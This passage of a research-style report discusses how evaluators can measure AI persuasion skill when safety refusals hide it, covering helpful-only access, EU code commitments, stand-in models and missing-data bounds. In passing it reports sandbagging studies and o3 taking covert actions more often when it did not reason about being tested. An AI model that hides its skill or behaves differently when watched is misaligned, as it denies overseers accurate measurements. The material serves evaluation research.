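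*n* = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² ≈ 1,570

A standard deviation of 20 is realistic. The confidence intervals for the two versions of GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments imply values of about 17 to 23, if the researchers split participants evenly between the promoting and debunking conditions.

Five arms of this size would need 7,850 people. The locked arm could be smaller, since it only has to show a large drop. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many people per arm.

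Showing equivalence within a margin takes slightly more people than detecting a difference the size of that margin. With a margin of 2 points and no true difference, 80% power requires about 1,710 people per arm. If the true difference is half a point, the requirement rises to about 2,200. This margin is not especially strict, because it is 17% of a 12-point effect.

More participants can't compensate for differences between training runs. Cao and colleagues found that repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed changed compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. If persuasive effect also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of τ, and each of two fine-tuned arms spreads *n* people over *m* runs, the standard error of the difference between them is:

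√(2σ²/*n* + 2τ²/*m*)

With 1,570 people per arm and no variation between runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms is 0.7 points. If the standard deviation between runs (τ) is 1 point and each arm uses a single run, the standard error rises to 1.6 points. Using five runs per arm lowers it to about 0.95 with the same number of people. It is therefore better to divide each arm's participants among several separately trained copies of the model than to have them all talk to one copy.

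### From harmless topics to harmful ones

Both recovery methods could pass this test and still might not recover all of a model's skill on harmful topics. The test's refusals would be recent additions, whereas a developer may build refusals in throughout training. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards.

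A model may also hide skill on some topics and not others. In the auditing game, training on one task improved performance on many tasks in a model that underperformed broadly. But when a model underperformed only on the computer security task, training on other tasks recovered almost none of that skill. If a model suppresses its persuasion skill only when promoting violence, training it to argue about tax policy might also fail to recover that skill.

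Models can give weaker answers on harmful subjects without refusing. In *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild*, a model gave less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user who was stressed about planning to rob a bank than to one who was stressed about an exam. The effect was small, but a known-answer test on harmless topics would miss it.

Nikolić and colleagues came closer to natural refusals by rewording school mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, without changing the calculations. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. When prompt-based methods got past these refusals, accuracy fell by as much as 26% compared with problems reworded to involve harmless subjects such as unicorns. That experiment is difficult to copy for persuasion, because changing the subject of an argument also changes how easily people are persuaded.

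## What outside evaluators can use without a helpful-only model

An evaluator who has a helpful-only model doesn't need to remove refusals, although that model may be colder or more agreeable than the original. Most outside evaluators can't get one, but they can test a substitute, or test the released model and calculate how much refusals could be lowering its measured skill.

### Who has access now

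Developers' own staff have the fullest access, but some government institutes also get versions with fewer safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's testing focuses on national security, and the announcement does not mention persuasion.

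For private evaluators, access depends on the company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, largely using their own survey answers. OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai reported giving at least one outside tester a "helpful-only" or base model. The two aren't equivalent, because base models can refuse too. Google DeepMind reported switching off the safety filters around Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would not affect refusals the model learned in training. The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

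Access given for one purpose does not help evaluators who study something else. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5 covered subjects such as biology, cybersecurity, automated AI research and deception, but none had persuasion as a listed subject.

Outside testers also get little time. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. That may be enough for automated tests, but a persuasion experiment on people also needs an ethics review, a pilot and time to recruit participants.

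### The European code and three levels of access

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to giving evaluators more than this. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

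Under the code's safety rules, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories commit to giving evaluation teams, including independent ones, adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. It also provides for engineering support to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a model's scores. These commitments cover persuasion tests because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must assess.

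The commitments have several gaps. A company that has never made a helpful-only version has none to share. Companies can also skip outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three access levels to make the code's requirements more concrete. Each level happens to allow a different way of dealing with refusals.

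| Level | Access to the model | Way of dealing with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Messages and replies, including from helpful-only versions, with filters off if needed | Test the developer's own refusal-free version |
| AL2 | AL1, plus unfiltered fine-tuning and the probabilities of output words | Fine-tune the model |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to activations and custom training objectives | Delete the refusal direction |

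Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as clearly within developers' reach. They found no case of outside evaluators trying AL3 on a closed model. They acknowledge that the code can be interpreted in other ways.

AL1 is usually enough for persuasion research because the evaluator only needs the model to hold conversations. A developer worried about trade secrets has a reason to share its existing helpful-only version, since this reveals less about the model's internals than letting outsiders make their own.

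### Why developers limit access, and possible answers

Developers' main concern is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report that Google supported, lists risks including model theft, stolen login details and accidental exposure. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack. Even an honest evaluator could leak a method for getting around safeguards.

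Access also takes money and staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, supervise the work and answer questions, often just before a release. A longer test may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer describe the final version.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers, using accounts that expire automatically, recording what evaluators do and requiring confidentiality agreements. A standard procedure and a single contact person would reduce the burden.

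The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the logging of flagged conversations. Although this case involved filters rather than helpful-only models, it supports developers' concern about losing track of access. But it also weakens the argument that developers can't supervise a few vetted evaluators.

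Testing a model's persuasion skill requires less dangerous access than testing its weapons capabilities. The developer could keep its filters for biology and cybersecurity while giving evaluators a version that does not refuse to argue. Evaluators could also fix the topics and instructions in advance, so that participants can't use the model for anything else.

If a developer won't share the model even on these terms, it could run a test that an outsider designs. The outsider would choose the topics, publish an analysis plan and recruit the participants. Software would randomly connect each participant to the released model or the helpful-only version on the developer's servers. The outsider would receive the transcripts and ratings without controlling the model.

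Some companies already do part of this. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings so that the company could reproduce them. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed to METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. But a confirmation gives outsiders no data to reanalyse. If a test ran on the developer's servers, outsiders would still have to trust that the company used the version it described. They could partly check this by including requests that the released model always refuses.

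Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, proposes more broadly that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. The proposal concerns tests for loss of control over AI, but the same reasoning applies to persuasion. If a company relies on a helpful-only model to judge manipulation risk and doesn't give outsiders equivalent access, they have to check its conclusion with weaker tools.

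### Publishing scores before and after safety training

Developers could also publish results for both the safeguarded and helpful-only versions without sharing either one. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report these results publicly in at least some form and give the details to approved government bodies. They reviewed company reports from 2024 and early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested both versions, and that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place.

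The two scores support different decisions. If a model is highly persuasive with its refusals removed but otherwise reliably refuses harmful tasks, a company might reasonably offer it through a monitored service but not publish its weights. If a model is unpersuasive but willing to attempt harmful tasks, releasing it may be safe, but the company should improve its refusals before releasing a more capable model.

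Terms such as "low-refusal" and "pre-mitigation" need clear definitions. Anthropic described some model versions as "low-refusal" without reporting how often they refused. Meta described a cybersecurity test as running "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. Bowen and colleagues propose that a version should count as "pre-mitigation" only if it complies with every request it can fulfil.

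For both the released and earlier versions of a model, a useful report on persuasion would give the attempt rate, the average effect when the model tries, and the average effect across all conversations. Readers could then tell whether safety training made the model less willing, less skilled or both. If the released version moved people 6 points overall but 12 when it tried, and the earlier version also moved them 12, refusals would account for the whole difference.

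OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report whether refusals affected their results and how many samples the refusals compromised. It also recommends describing a score as a lower bound if the score is still rising when the evaluator runs out of time or computing power. A developer's own score for a helpful-only model should also be described as a lower bound, since the developer may not have searched hard for the most persuasive instructions.

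### Harmless topics that resemble harmful ones

Without a helpful-only model, an evaluator can test the released model on a harmless topic that resembles the harmful one. This works fairly well for factual knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and o1 on chemistry questions that were related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough for the models to answer. The models knew about the same amount, both answering 70–75% correctly, but they differed greatly in willingness. GPT-4o complied with 50% of realistic dangerous requests based on the same questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

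The chemistry test works because harmless and harmful questions can draw on the same facts. A persuasion evaluator has to match the situation instead. The harmless and harmful topics should involve the same kind of request, such as changing a belief or taking an action, and listeners should start out equally doubtful. The amount of supporting evidence and how much the listener would have to give up should also be similar. For example, an evaluator interested in extremist recruitment might test whether a model can persuade people to give up several evenings a week for a harmless community group.

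Performance on a harmless persuasion task can be a misleading guide to performance on a harmful one, even when the tasks are closely matched. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, promoting and debunking involved the same kinds of theories, participants and conversations. Yet of three leading models, Gemini 3 Pro was the best at debunking and the worst at promoting, while Claude Opus 4.6 was the reverse.

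Gemini's lower attempt rate does not explain this reversal. If each model lowered belief by 20 points whenever it failed to promote the theory, then in the conversations where it did try, belief would have risen by about 21 points for Gemini, 23.5 for Grok 4 and 24.5 for Claude, which still puts Gemini last. Chance may account for some of the differences, but an evaluator who had only the debunking results would have ranked the models wrongly.

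Studies that use harmless topics probably overestimate the average effect of harmful persuasion, because most people have moral objections to violence that they don't have to joining a community group. But the average may be the wrong measure for recruitment, where the danger comes from the few people who are unusually receptive. A study of ordinary volunteers could underestimate the effect on those few.

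Evaluators can estimate the error in predictions for harmful topics by testing the same method on pairs of safe topics. They would predict the model's persuasive effect on one topic from its measured effect on the other, then compare the prediction with the real result. If these predictions are typically wrong by 5 points, a prediction for a harmful topic needs a margin of at least 5 points.

### Stand-in models

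Outside evaluators can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and test what anyone with a copy of the weights could do. This matters because a manipulator may choose an open model over a closed one that refuses. The result will usually underestimate a stronger closed model's skill.

The gap between open and closed models on general benchmarks is a poor guide to their gap in persuasion, which could be larger or smaller. Those benchmarks mostly have correct answers, and developers compete to improve their scores. Persuasiveness depends heavily on later training and on how a model writes. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by about 3 points. At that rate, each month of lag would correspond to about half a point, but progress may come in jumps. Choosing among several replies can offset a lag, as it did for a small Llama model. Evaluators should therefore measure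 the persuasion gap by comparing open and closed models on topics that both will discuss.

**An older model that customers can still fine-tune** comes from the same developer as the model of interest, so it may have had similar training. The evaluator can also compare it before and after removing its refusals. But a model's age can matter more than whether it refuses. In the conspiracy experiments, three newer models with their normal safeguards raised belief by more than GPT-4o did with its refusals removed.

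Evaluators also can't estimate a new model's persuasion skill by adding the gain that refusal removal produced in an older model. Adding GPT-4o's gain of 1.7 points to GPT-5.2's result of −14.0 would give −12.3, an implausibly low estimate of how persuasive GPT-5.2 can be.

**A released model that seldom refuses** needs no modification, so refusal removal can't have damaged it. Its score also shows how persuasive a model the public can already use. If one leading model argues for conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations and raises belief in them by 23 points, people can get that level of persuasion even if a rival model refuses.

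The score is weaker evidence about a rival that refuses. The rival may be more capable, since stronger models in one of the automated tests tended to correct false claims more often instead of supporting them. An evaluator who tests only willing models could therefore miss the most persuasive one. Fewer models are willing as the topics become more harmful, and those are the topics where evaluators most need a substitute.

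### Simulated listeners and attempt rates

Simulated listeners let evaluators test harmful topics without exposing people to harmful arguments. But the persuader can still refuse, so evaluators need a model that will comply. A safety-trained listener may also reject a harmful claim however good the argument is, which would make the persuader seem less skilled than it is.

The persuader may also infer that it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13.2% of test cases and in 24.2% after researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated. Nobody has shown the same effect for persuasion, but a model that infers it is being tested might argue more cautiously. Conversations with artificial listeners could make that inference more likely.

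Evaluators can check simulated listeners by running the same harmless conversations with them and with real people. If simulated opinions move twice as far as real ones, the evaluator can halve the score. That correction may not hold for harmful topics, and the evaluator wouldn't know whether the corrected score was too high or too low. Simulations are safer to use for comparing two versions of a model than for predicting how many people a model would persuade.

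Attempt rates are even easier to measure, because they don't require a listener whose opinion can change. Evaluators can use them to check whether safeguards work and whether a model has become more willing to attempt persuasion since the last release, but not to measure its skill.

An evaluator can roughly estimate the released model's persuasive effect on harmful topics by multiplying its attempt rate on those topics by its effect on harmless ones. With a 60% attempt rate and a 12-point effect, the estimate is 7.2 points. This assumes that the model argues as well for harmful positions as for harmless ones, that people are equally receptive to both, and that refusals have no effect. To estimate latent skill, the evaluator would leave out the attempt rate and use the 12 points measured on harmless topics.

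### Treating refusals as missing data

An evaluator can also test the model without modifying it and treat refused conversations as missing data, much as a pollster treats people who don't answer. The evaluator uses the observed results from conversations where the model argued and considers a range of possible results for those it refused.

As before, let *a* be the attempt rate and *e1* the average effect when the model tries. Let *u* be the average effect it would have had in the other conversations if it had tried there too. Then:

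latent effect = *a* × *e1* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Researchers can measure *e0*, the effect that refusals actually had, but without a willing version of the model they have to make an assumption about *u*.

Suppose a model tries to persuade in 80% of conversations and moves people 10 points when it does. If refusals count as zero, the average effect across all conversations is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If the model would have been equally persuasive on the refused topics, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. If it could have moved people 20 points on those topics, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. The table repeats the calculation for other attempt rates, keeping the effect at 10 points when the model tries.

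| Attempt rate | Refusals count as zero | Refused topics behave alike | Refused topics could reach 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 19 |

The range is narrow when a model rarely refuses and widens as refusals increase. At a 10% attempt rate, the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed ceiling.

The 20-point ceiling is a guess. An evaluator could base it on the largest effect measured on similar topics for any model that complies, or on the effect of a stand-in model that doesn't refuse. If a stand-in moves people 14 points on the topics that the closed model refuses, the estimate for the example becomes 8 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8. The stand-in is a weaker model, but it is used only where data are missing, so a 5-point error in its result changes the estimate by 1 point.

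Evaluators can use the rating scale to calculate the largest average effect a model could have had without refusals, without guessing how persuasive it would have been. Final ratings run from 0 to 100, so arguing instead of refusing could have raised a rating by at most 100 points. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to promote conspiracy theories in about 3% of conversations, so those conversations could add at most 3 points to its average effect of 23.2, for a maximum of 26.2. Gemini 3 Pro failed to promote them in 12% of conversations, and its maximum is 28.1.

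For GPT-5.2, which failed to promote the theories in 78.6% of conversations, the same calculation gives a bound of 64.6 points. People who start near the middle of the scale cannot move that far, so the bound rules out nothing for them. Missing-data bounds are therefore most informative for the models where removing refusals is least necessary.

These bounds cover only the uncertainty from refusals. With about 160 participants for each combination of model and instruction, chance alone could shift the average by about 3 points in either direction if opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20. Better instructions could raise the effect further, and half-hearted arguments count as full attempts. An evaluator who wants an upper bound has to allow for all of these.

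Evaluators also need to calculate the bounds separately for each topic. Suppose the model in the example argued every time on eight topics and refused every time on two. Its average of 8 to 12 points would look fairly precise, but the range for each refused topic would be 0 to 20. The evaluator would have learned almost nothing about those two topics, which might be the dangerous ones.

### Limits on what researchers may test

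Even with a perfect refusal-free model, an evaluator could not ethically test some topics on people, such as recruitment for terrorism. Participants have to consent, but warning them that an AI will try to mislead them could make them suspicious and lower the measured effect. Researchers may therefore describe the study in general terms and explain the deception afterwards. This deception is easier to justify when the AI promotes an invented investment fund than when it argues for violence.

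Debriefing can work, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, where belief ended lower than it started. But it prevents researchers from measuring how long the harmful effect would have lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues could recontact participants later because a changed opinion on an ordinary policy needed no correction. A researcher who promotes a false or dangerous claim can't ethically leave people believing it to see whether the belief fades.

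Ethical recruitment may also exclude the people most at risk, such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. Excluding them makes a study safer but may cause evaluators to underestimate the worst effects. Some refusal-free models suggest dangerous acts without being asked, so evaluators may need a filter that stops a conversation when this happens. They should report how many conversations the filter stopped, because those are missing data too.

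### Comparing the options

The direction of error below refers to estimates of how persuasive the closed model would be without refusals.

| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Developer's permission | Skill of a closely related version | Either way, because of side effects; too low with weak instructions |
| Developer-run test to an outsider's design | Developer's cooperation | The same, without handing over the model | The same, plus any error in which version the developer runs |
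| Published scores before and after safety training | None | Effect of safety training on willingness and skill | Often too low, if the developer's instructions were weak |
| Matched harmless topics | Released model | Skill on a similar but safer task | Probably too high for most listeners; too low for unusually receptive ones |
| Open-weight stand-in | Published weights | Skill available to anyone with the weights | Usually too low for a stronger closed model |
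| Older model with fine-tuning | Provider's interface | Skill of an earlier model | Usually too low |
| Released model that seldom refuses | Ordinary access | Persuasion already available to the public | Too low if the refusing model is more capable |
| Simulated listeners | A willing persuader | Effect on another language model | Unknown |
| Attempt rate alone | Ordinary access | Willingness to argue | Not an estimate of skill |
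| Missing-data bounds | Released model and human participants | A range for the effect without refusals | Too low if the assumed ceiling is too low; very wide when refusals are common |
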